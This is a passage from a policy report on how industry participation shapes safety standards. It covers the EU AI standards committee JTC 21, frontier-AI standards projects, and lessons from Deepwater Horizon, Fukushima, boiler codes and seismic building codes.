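| Others (the remainder) | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four representatives at the time of the count.

The list is missing at least a quarter of the experts, since the Commission told the investigators that more than 200 took part. The investigators also couldn't confirm the membership of everyone who claimed it. The list may overrepresent consultants, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to mention the committee on LinkedIn than a civil servant does. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to assume a bias in who advertises their membership.

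The committee's own survey seems to contradict the count. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent its members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The Commission doesn't give the number of replies or define "independents", and the full results are on a platform that outsiders can't use.

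Both figures could be right. If the 24 consultants call themselves independents, and the 29 people in the last row of the table are officials or work for themselves, the non-industry groups make up 89 of the same 143 people, or 62 per cent. If the consultants count as industry instead, the figure falls to 45 per cent. Whether industry has a majority may therefore depend on who pays the consultants, which they don't have to disclose publicly. ANSI's rule, which puts a consultant in the same category as her client, would settle the question if JTC 21 had it.

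CEN and CENELEC state that JTC 21 has the widest participation "ever engaged in European AI standardization". This is a modest claim, because JTC 21 has done most of that work since 2021. Smith goes further, claiming that it is the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with other committees that would test Smith's claim.

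The claim has some support, though. The EU formally recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work, and all four follow JTC 21. The Commission pays them a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, including those on AI. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group, while the environmental one mostly monitors the work.

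These organisations can't vote. The national committees that decide how each country votes are less diverse than the groups of experts who write the drafts, and a smaller share of their members come from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory found that only 2 of the 89 members of the British AI committee came from civil society. Civil society made up 4 per cent of the French committee, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee came from industry.

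### Influence and numbers

A head count gives the same weight to an expert who attends every meeting and one who never opens the documents. It also doesn't reveal coordination. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries raised their hands and voiced very similar opinions, before the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but can argue for it with more or less enthusiasm.

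Other cases suggest that small groups can have more influence than their numbers imply. The organisation for small businesses chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, is one of a handful of civil society members, but he co-edits the risk management standard and so helps decide how the committee words its main rules on risk.

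The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 supports the same conclusion. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a Microsoft employee edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The companies that wanted JTC 21 to adopt the standard still failed to get it adopted. An expert who sat on both committees said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged its definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. The expert also said that ISO/IEC standards often remained recommendations because technology companies lobbied against requirements, which cost them money.

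This testimony is anonymous and was selected by a campaign group. If it is accurate, the same kinds of company took part in both committees but got different results. The obvious difference is that the European text had to satisfy a regulator. For catastrophic risk, a legal demand for strict requirements may therefore matter more than a few extra seats for safety groups.

A better study of influence would trace each change in a draft to the person who proposed it and record who objected. It would need the comments and minutes, which JTC 21 keeps confidential.

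### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings made public. The code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting, bars participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for, unless they have consent or the official minutes include that information.

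The European Commission answered that it didn't have the experts' affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, so the public has no overriding interest in the preparatory papers. It also argued that releasing them would harm the business of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude the companies that make AI systems and know most about them.

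The EU's highest court has ruled that the public should have access to finished harmonised standards. But it took no position on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them and is working to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness and suggested several ways to do so.

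Because the committees' deliberations are secret, an outsider can't tell why a published standard omits mass-casualty misuse. Nobody may have proposed a requirement, somebody may have proposed one and withdrawn it for lack of a test, or companies may have objected until the committee dropped it. The first would call for different participants, the second for more research and the third for different voting rules.

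### Projects on severe risk

As of October 2026, the Commission still hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models, so the work closest to frontier AI was happening outside JTC 21.

In June 2026 ANSI invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join project INCITS 594-202x. INCITS is an American developer of information technology standards, and "202x" is a placeholder for the year of publication. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a framework covering every stage of managing the "unique risks" of the most advanced general-purpose systems, including new biological and cybersecurity threats. No other formal consensus project discussed here covers these dangers so explicitly in its scope.

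Rohit Israni, who runs the company CertientAI, chairs the INCITS committee on AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, supports the project. Its director led a session on the subject at an ANSI conference in July, with speakers from Microsoft, the government agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI has not announced a completion date or said whether the framework will contain requirements or only recommendations.

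The Forum's support fits poorly with the simplest sceptical account, that companies attend to block strict rules. Frontier developers already have safety frameworks, so a standard close to those would require little change from them and would put pressure on competitors that have none. But the same motive could lead them to oppose anything stricter than what they already do. ANSI's balance rules limit how many votes producers can have, but don't stop the developers from agreeing on a position beforehand or from being the only participants who know how the models behave.

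SC 42 has a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the page for a podcast recorded in May, calls the item new and names Gealy as its leader. Preliminary items have no timetable. If the committee makes this one a formal proposal at the end of 2026 and the project takes the normal maximum of 36 months, the standard will appear at the end of 2029.

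Gealy also edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming of large language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score a model, and red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Portail Qualité listed the ISO/IEC 42119 series as still under development in July 2026, and SC 42 has not announced a publication date in the available record.

ISO/IEC 42119-8 may be important because an agreed method for red teaming would give later standards a verifiable test to cite, though it wouldn't reveal the true rate of catastrophe. A committee could then require a developer to attack its model by that method before release.

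China plays a large part in international work on AI standards, mostly on subjects other than rare catastrophic failures. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives figures from the government's market regulator. Of the 78 standards, 29 are general, covering subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, including smart cities, manufacturing, logistics and water management.

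The regulator also reported that China and several other countries had jointly developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the poisoning of models with corrupted data. This is probably ISO/IEC TS 25568, which has a very similar title and was still under development in July. Neither example is a rare catastrophe, even though China's domestic safety framework covers weapons and loss of human control.

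The figure of 78 is hard to interpret because Xinhua doesn't explain what counts as leading a standard or how many of the 78 are finished. SC 42 had published only 44 standards by July, so many of China's projects must be unfinished or belong to other committees. A country that leads a project has influence over the first draft and the agenda, but it still has only one vote in ISO and IEC.

### The pace of AI models

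Cybersecurity allows a direct comparison of how fast the committees and the technology move. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. JTC 21 sent its draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems to enquiry on 7 May. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two newer models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. JTC 21's draft was still awaiting publication when that report came out.

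A standard that set the difficulty of its tests in April would therefore have been out of date before it appeared. A committee can avoid some of this problem by specifying the test procedure instead. For example, it could require a developer to test its defences against the most capable attacking model on a list that a named laboratory updates every three months. An auditor could check the date of the list and the test records, and the committee wouldn't have to reopen the standard each time a stronger model came out.

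## Accident investigations that examined industry standards: Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

No inquiry has yet traced a catastrophe to an AI standard. Investigators in other industries have examined the role of standards in accidents, with access to witnesses and the kind of internal papers that AI committees keep confidential. Two especially relevant cases are the 2010 oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico and the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. In both, people from the industry had a large part in writing the technical rules, and those rules left out the danger that led to the accident.

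### The blowout and the missing rules

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find out why. The commission worked for six months without the power to compel witnesses and reported in January 2011.

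BP, which operated the well, was closing it temporarily. Its contractor Halliburton pumped cement to the bottom to keep oil and gas out, although the mixture had repeatedly failed Halliburton's laboratory tests. The crew then ran a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for anything leaking in. The test clearly showed a leak, but the crew misread it, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023), a compilation of the inquiries' findings. The blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed that should close off a well in an emergency, then failed to seal it.

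Federal regulations contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and none for the negative-pressure test. Other regulations didn't account for the difficulties of deep water.

### A standard-setter that also lobbied

The commission's chapter on the industry, *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), blames part of this gap on the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association. API wrote most of the industry's safety standards, and the Department of the Interior, which regulated offshore drilling, had long been adopting them as formal regulations. API was also the industry's main lobbyist and regularly opposed new safety rules that would raise its members' costs.

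The two roles conflict because, if a regulator tends to turn voluntary standards into law, a company that helps write a strict standard may be writing an expensive law for itself. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards had increasingly failed to reflect the industry's best practice and instead expressed the "lowest common denominator", which the commission took to mean a standard that almost all operators could easily meet. The commission concluded that because the Department of the Interior relied on API, API's weak standards had undermined the whole federal system.

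The best-documented dispute was over safety management systems, which require a company to identify the hazards in its own operations and show how it controls them. Britain introduced a version of this approach, the safety case, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. API wrote a voluntary American version, Recommended Practice 75, in 1993. The regulator tried to make these systems compulsory in the early 2000s, but API resisted for years. The Department of the Interior imposed the requirement a few months after the blowout, almost two decades after Britain did. Its rule incorporated Recommended Practice 75.

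In this case, API's members agreed on a text that the regulator could use, but they fought over whether companies should have to follow it. A better voting rule wouldn't have prevented this failure, which differs from the one in the voting models, where members dilute the text itself.

Liability law gave companies little reason to welcome new rules. It capped an offshore operator's liability for damages under federal law at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, while the losses from Macondo ran to tens of billions. An operator lost the cap if it had been grossly negligent or had violated an applicable regulation. A new regulation on a practice such as cement testing would therefore have given operators another way to lose the cap.

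### API's reply

API responded on the day the commission's report came out. In Van Ryan (2011), *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, a statement on API's website, an API director accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". API pointed out that it had run a standards programme since the 1920s and had produced more than 235 standards for exploration and production. Government regulations referred to 80 of them. API offered this figure as a sign of quality, but the commission had criticised the regulator for depending on API.

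API could also have cited its accreditation by ANSI, which requires an open process and a balance of interests. But under ANSI's rules, an oil company that uses a blowout preventer and the manufacturer that sells it count as different interests, even though both may want to avoid an expensive new test. The rules also don't stop an accredited standards developer from lobbying.

API reasonably objected that the evidence was thin. The phrase "lowest common denominator" comes from one unnamed person. The commission did meet many times with industry leaders, who had little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own association, but it didn't support the charge by comparing API's standards one by one with stricter practice elsewhere. It recommended that an independent consultant help the government compare American standards with the highest international ones, which suggests that nobody had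 done so thoroughly.

The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, so the nature of the work probably doesn't explain the difference. Differences in regulation, culture and the age of equipment could all have contributed, and API's standards are only one factor.

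Deaths at work are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, but in 2005, in the middle of that period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls, and neglected the safety of the industrial process. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a falling rate of rude or inaccurate answers from its model as evidence about catastrophic misuse.

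Losses of well control gave the industry a better warning sign. Companies reported 79 of them in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, or between five and six a year. Most did little harm, but each began in the same way as a major blowout. A standards committee could have studied them to see which barriers failed and how often. According to the National Academies, a 2012 expert inquiry found that neither the companies nor the regulator had used data on incidents and near misses to adjust their standards. API had opposed changes to the reporting rule that would have helped identify such risks.

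The commission's lawyers traced every technical failure to management errors by BP, Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean, so API was not the main cause of the blowout. Halliburton could tell that its cement had failed its tests without a stricter standard. But a regulation requiring a successful cement test before work continued might still have stopped the job, because an inspector or a worried engineer could have pointed to it.

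### The nuclear operators' alternative

The commission wanted the oil industry to copy some features of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear companies founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends inspectors to each plant every two years and grades what they find, rather than trying to negotiate a minimum that all its members can accept.

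An INPO inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spend two weeks on site and several more on preparation and review. INPO discourages checklists, and its teams watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 (problems serious enough to shut the plant down).

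At a private meeting each year, INPO's president reads out every plant's grade to the chief executives of all 26 companies. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also charges badly rated plants more. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, slightly less than $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. This allowed it to pay its experts as much as the industry did, which government agencies usually can't do.

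INPO's most famous intervention shows how much its power depends on a regulator. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, whose concerns led the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission to order the plant to close. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure had not been enough on its own, and the process took more than three years.

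*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO with helping to reduce emergency reactor shutdowns and cut the rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. But every American nuclear company belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group, and regulation and technology also changed over the same period. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

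The commission described API as "culturally ill-suited" to leading a safety revolution because it was "a consensus-based organization", and concluded that any new safety institute should operate separately from it. The commission also argued that API's record of lobbying made it unfit to police the industry. INPO differs from API in both respects, so its record can't show whether consensus or lobbying hindered API more. The distinction matters for AI because ISO, IEC and IEEE work by consensus but aren't trade associations. Some of their members lobby, but the bodies themselves don't campaign against regulation on an industry's behalf.

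The commission acknowledged that INPO oversees a limited number of fixed sites and familiar designs, whereas drilling keeps moving to new places and new technology, as ExxonMobil's chief executive had told the commissioners. Oil companies might also hesitate to show their equipment to inspectors on loan from a competitor. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having only a handful of leading developers, all of whom would suffer if one caused a disaster, but these developers guard their methods closely and change their models every few months, as in drilling.

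The inquiries that followed recommended reforms beyond a better trade association. The National Academies list recommendations for regular outside audits of safety management systems, government approval at critical points in drilling, and a mix of a few detailed regulations and a general duty to manage risk. They issued further reports on safety culture in 2016 and inspections in 2021, so the reforms were still under discussion more than a decade after the accident.

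### The tsunami method of 2002

The Fukushima case concerns the height of the largest tsunami that a plant should withstand. In February 2002 a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional body, published *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*. It became the standard procedure for the country's nuclear operators.

According to the Science Council of Japan's *Tsunami Countermeasures at Japan's Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), engineers using the method first checked that their computer model could reproduce past tsunamis that had left reliable traces. They then simulated waves from possible earthquakes along the edges of tectonic plates and on known undersea faults. The highest wave the model produced at the plant became the design height.

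The answer depended heavily on which earthquakes the engineers simulated. The maps that accompanied the method showed possible sources along the Pacific coast, but none along the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima. The trench is a deep line in the seabed where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. No large tsunami from that part of the trench had been recorded.

At the Onagawa plant, further north, the method included an earthquake source that could produce very large waves, and it gave a height of 13.6 metres. The 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high there, and the plant stood on ground at 14.8 metres. At Fukushima Daiichi, the method left out that source and gave 5.7 metres. This comparison suggests that the simulations were adequate but the list of earthquakes was incomplete.

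The method still made the plant somewhat safer. Fukushima Daiichi's original licence assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the wave from a 1960 earthquake in Chile. After the new calculation, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the motors of the seawater pumps that carried heat from the reactors to the sea. But Japan's nuclear regulator did not review TEPCO's analysis or update the licence, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012).

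### A contrary forecast and a deferred decision

In July 2002, five months after the method appeared, the government's earthquake research body took a different view, warning that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a type that causes unusually large tsunamis, could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. The body didn't say how to model such an earthquake in a place with no record of one, and the civil engineers' method had no procedure for quickly incorporating new findings.

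The forecast had little effect on the plant until the regulator told operators to recheck their designs against new guidelines issued in 2006. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* uses court records to reconstruct what happened next. TEPCO's civil engineers decided to use the government forecast, and in the spring of 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The main buildings of four of the six reactors stood on ground at 10 metres. The engineers began planning a breakwater and a seawall.

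Their managers were not persuaded. "Academics can say it's possible as much as they like," the head of the department later told investigators, but he didn't think the forecast was good enough to design from. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. TEPCO would keep the old design height until the society answered. One of the engineers later testified that he "lost heart", and his group manager saw the decision as "buying time".

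| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Built the first reactors at 10 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m | Raised the pump motors |
| 2007 | Fukushima Prefecture's flood map | About 5 m | None needed |
| 2008 | Government earthquake forecast | Up to 15.7 m | Referred it to the civil engineers |
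| 2008 | Draft research on a tsunami in the year 869 | Up to 9.2 m | Told the regulator the next year, but built nothing |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer data | 6.1 m | Sealed some pump motors |

The society expected to finish its study in October 2012. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami about 13 metres high towards the plant. The water ran up the slope to between 14 and 15 metres around most of the main buildings. It destroyed the pumps and flooded electrical equipment, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down over the next three days.

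A prompt decision in 2008 might not have saved the plant. TEPCO's staff expected a breakwater to take four years to build, so it would have been finished in 2012, after the accident. In the simulation, the highest wave came over the southern end of the site, and the water in front of the reactors stayed lower than the ground they stood on. A wall built only where the simulation showed flooding might therefore have left the front open to the real wave. Cheaper measures had a better chance of working. The Carnegie Endowment suggests TEPCO could have moved the emergency generators and batteries uphill or into watertight rooms, which would have helped whatever direction the water came from.

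TEPCO didn't need an exact tsunami forecast to see the value of such measures. In 2006 it told the regulator that water one metre above ground level would knock out the plant's power supply. In 2007 a government safety organisation studied 16 earlier incidents at nuclear plants and estimated how likely each would be to damage the core if it happened at a Japanese reactor. For a flood like one in France in 1999, the estimate was 0.15 to 3.5 per cent for Japan's boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima. For the other 15 incidents it was less than one in 100 million. The organisation recommended watertight doors.

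### Who wrote the method

After the accident, newspapers and websites reported that power companies and their associates had filled most of the seats on the subcommittee. The society's president replied in Sakata (2011), *On the Report "Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants"*. He didn't deny that many members worked for power companies, but argued that they took part as safety specialists who understood how engineers design a plant. He also argued that vested interests could not influence the method because it was an objective procedure based on a comprehensive survey of past tsunamis.

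His first argument is reasonable, because a committee without plant engineers might produce a method that nobody can use. His second is weaker. Engineers had to choose which earthquakes to simulate, and a survey of past tsunamis can't settle whether to include an unprecedented earthquake. An engineer whose employer would have to pay for a seawall may sincerely demand more evidence before including that earthquake.

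The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Committee Members* (2012) lists the subcommittee's members in December 2012, who included staff from at least seven power companies, university researchers and government scientists. This was ten years after the method came out, so the list is only a rough guide to who wrote the method. Kenji Satake, whose research lay behind the 9.2-metre estimate, was also a member by then. The subcommittee therefore had access to at least some of the contrary evidence, as defenders of consensus would hope, but it did not act in time.

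Companies still pay for this work. Eleven of them commissioned a later phase of the research, for which the Japan Society of Civil Engineers checked for conflicts of interest. The society's *Preliminary Review by the Steering Group* reported that no more than half of the members came from those companies, the electricity industry's research institute and firms that might win tsunami contracts. By comparison, ANSI has traditionally limited any one interest group to a third of the members for a safety standard.

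Unlike an ISO committee, this subcommittee didn't put its draft to a vote of national bodies, and no formal count of objections decided whether it passed. The society now describes the 2016 edition as a "technical reference book" (Matsuyama, 2021, *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016*). Fukushima is therefore evidence about what can happen when an industry's own experts write the accepted method, but it provides very little evidence about voting thresholds.

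### How much the method was to blame

Defenders of the method can point out that nobody else in authority had acted on the forecast either. The government's disaster council considered a huge tsunami off Fukushima but left it out of its 2006 report. Fukushima Prefecture drew its own flood map using a government manual and got a lower figure than TEPCO's. The Science Council of Japan found no essential difference between the two methods. Even the earthquake research body underestimated the danger. It forecast a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, and the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that occurred released about 16 times as much energy as one of that size would have.

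The Science Council nevertheless concluded that engineers should have included the trench off Fukushima. The method required them to consider possible earthquakes along plate boundaries as well as past ones, and the 2002 forecast was the kind of new knowledge that should have changed the list. On this reading, TEPCO should have applied that principle instead of relying on the published maps.

The inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, NAIIC, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people should have foreseen. Much of the responsibility lies with TEPCO, whose own engineers had produced the 15.7-metre figure and wanted to act on it. The standard mattered because, while the civil engineers studied the question, TEPCO's managers could keep using 5.7 metres, and later 6.1, without appearing to ignore the evidence. Companies in Europe similarly gained time when the EU postponed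 its high-risk AI rules because the standards were late. A regulator could reduce the incentive to wait by requiring protection against the worst credible estimate until the committee reports.

The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a private inquiry that revisited the accident ten years later, describes a wider habit of "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets a task, the operator completes it, and everyone treats the plant as safe. The alternative is to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and let the operator work out how to meet it. Such an objective would have covered a tsunami from any source. But a drafter would struggle to write it as a requirement under ISO/IEC rules, because requirements must be verifiable and no auditor can verify in advance that an accident will harm nobody. The rules therefore push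 committees towards setting tasks.

### The disasters that never happened

These two cases show, with names and dates, how industry influence on a standard can leave a rare danger uncovered. They can't show how often this happens, because accident inquiries don't cover the cases where a standard prevented a disaster, as some boiler and aircraft standards probably have.

A collection of accident inquiries could overstate how often industry pressure weakens standards, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 200 dangerous technologies each have a consensus standard. Industry pressure has weakened 40 of the standards, and each of these leaves a 5 per cent chance of disaster over 20 years. The other 160 are sound, and each leaves a 1 per cent chance. On average there will be 2 disasters under weak standards and 1.6 under sound ones, so about 56 per cent of inquiries will find a weak standard,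 even though only 20 per cent of the standards are weak.

Suppose instead that pressure has weakened 80 of the 200 standards, but that a weak standard leaves only a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The expected numbers are then 1.6 disasters under weak standards and 1.2 under sound ones, so inquiries will find a weak standard in 57 per cent of cases. Someone who read only the inquiries couldn't tell this scenario from the first, in which weakening is half as common but multiplies the risk by five rather than two.

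Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators know which danger materialised and look for the warning that the committee missed. They rarely count the other warnings it set aside that came to nothing. TEPCO's managers deserve criticism for doing so little about a forecast from an official body, but a committee that acted on every alarming paper would soon exhaust its members' patience and money.

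The selection problem is smaller for the 2011 tsunami, because it struck five nuclear plants and only Fukushima Daiichi had a severe accident. At the Tokai No. 2 plant, to the south, the civil engineers' method had given a tsunami height of 4.9 metres. In 2007 the local prefecture's flood map gave 5.7 metres, and the prefecture asked the plant's owner to respond. The owner raised its estimate to 6.1 metres and started building higher walls around the seawater pumps. The water in 2011 reached about 5.3 metres, above the old estimate and below the new one. The Science Council of Japan credits the walls with preventing an accident.

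The prefecture had used much the same method as the civil engineers. The difference came from a second estimate, by a body that didn't own the plant, which happened to be higher than the owner's. Fukushima Prefecture's estimate was lower than TEPCO's, so TEPCO had no reason to change anything. Five plants and one tsunami are too few to establish a general rule, but researchers could make a larger comparison of the same kind using the Gulf's 79 losses of well control. For each one, they could check which standard applied, whether the crew had followed it, and which barrier stopped the oil.

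## Standards for boilers, earthquakes and aircraft

The strongest evidence that committees can deal with severe hazards comes from standards for boilers, earthquakes and aircraft. One failure in these fields can kill dozens or hundreds of people, and engineers generally regard the standards as a success. People remember these cases because they succeeded, so the sample is biased toward success, whereas accident inquiries are biased toward failure. The cases are therefore a better guide to what a committee needs to succeed than to how often committees succeed.

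### Boilers

A steam boiler holds water well above its normal boiling point. If the metal gives way, much of the water turns to steam at once and the boiler bursts. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881). The count came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which found the most explosions, 47, in sawmills and other woodworking mills. An engineering handbook of the period, *Steam*, lists 198 explosions for 1887, with 652 people killed or badly wounded, and adds that many more probably went unrecorded.

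In March 1905 an explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. In response, Massachusetts set up a five-man board, which published the state's boiler rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published the first edition of its code, a book of 114 small pages, in 1915. ASME reports that 49 states and every Canadian province have since written parts of the code into law.

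The companies affected had a large part in writing the boiler code. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* lists eight committee members: the chairman, an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer, two boiler manufacturers and a mechanical engineer. Boiler manufacturers had a quarter of the seats, which would have satisfied ANSI's traditional limit of a third. Outside the committee, some manufacturers and railway managers opposed the code but didn't stop it, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

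Manufacturers also had a reason to want a single code, which would let them sell the same boiler everywhere. Each state with a boiler law required its own stamp, and one official of the time described a boiler that carried 22 stamps. AI developers that face different laws in different states may have a similar reason to support a common standard.

The committee could also rely on simple physics. Steam at pressure P in a cylinder of diameter D and wall thickness t puts a stress of PD/2t on the metal. In a boiler 60 inches across, with half-inch plate and steam at 100 pounds per square inch, the stress is 6,000 pounds per square inch. Boiler steel of the period broke at about 55,000, so the plate has a ninefold margin, before any allowance for weaker riveted joints. A committee can use this formula to set a minimum thickness, which an inspector can measure. The inspector can also fill the boiler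 with cold water and raise the pressure above its working level. This is much safer than testing with steam, because water hardly compresses and so releases little energy if the metal splits.

Inspectors enforced the code. In 1919 state officials founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which one of them described as the "enforcement body" of the ASME committee. By 1924 it had commissioned 338 inspectors and authorised 75 manufacturers to register boilers. Insurers had been inspecting boilers for much longer. Hartford, an insurer founded in 1866, wrote its own construction standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them the next year. Insurers have good reason to count explosions and find out what caused them, because they pay for each one.

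The code's effect is hard to measure. ASME calls the safety record of boilers built to the code "outstanding" but gives no count of explosions after 1915. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) gives 2,612 incidents for 1995 and 2,087 for 1996, but these include many kinds of failure, so they aren't comparable with the 170 explosions of 1880. *Pressure vessel safety*, a review article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes catastrophic failures as rare and credits codes and standards for this.

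Better technology must account for part of the improvement. Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and in the 1930s manufacturers began to X-ray welded drums and fit reliable flame controls. The earlier case of American steamboats suggests that a simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study, found that a federal safety law of 1852 sharply reduced steamboat explosions at first, whereas a law of 1838 did not. But steamboat boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, and government research on boilers may have helped more than either law.

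Boilers also provide little evidence about rare failures. With 170 explosions a year, the count would typically vary by about 13 by chance, so the effect of a rule that halved the risk would be clear within a year. If a disaster happened once in 50 years and a rule halved its frequency, a committee might wait many centuries to be sure the rule had worked. The ASME code shows that a committee that includes manufacturers can write strict requirements that states will enforce, but the ASME committee had far more failures to learn from than a committee on AI catastrophes would.

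### A collapse target for earthquakes

A modern building may stand for a century without a severe earthquake, so engineers can't adjust a building code by counting collapses. The American Society of Civil Engineers instead sets an explicit target for the risk of collapse in ASCE 7, its standard for the loads that buildings must withstand. Since the 2010 edition, the standard's earthquake maps have been based on a target of a 1 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 1 in 5,000 a year. Most American cities apply ASCE 7 through a model building code.

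The method comes from *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* (Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues, 2007) and combines two curves. The first, the hazard curve, gives the yearly probability that shaking at a place will exceed each level. The US Geological Survey (USGS), a government science agency, produces these curves and expresses shaking as the acceleration a building would undergo, in multiples of gravity (g).

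The collapse curve gives the probability that a building will collapse at each level of shaking. Engineers on a government-funded project simulated the effects of severe earthquakes on buildings designed to the existing rules. Luco and colleagues concluded from this work that a building has about a 10 per cent chance of collapse at the level of shaking on the design map. They assumed that the logarithm of the shaking needed to bring a building down follows a bell curve with a standard deviation, β, of 0.8. With these figures, the chance of collapse is about 1.6 per cent at half the mapped shaking and 34 per cent at twice the mapped shaking.

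The yearly probability of collapse is then

P(collapse) = ∫ P(shaking > c) f(c) dc

Here c is the shaking at which the building would collapse, and f(c) is the probability density of c. The formula finds how often shaking exceeds each strength the building might have and averages the results.

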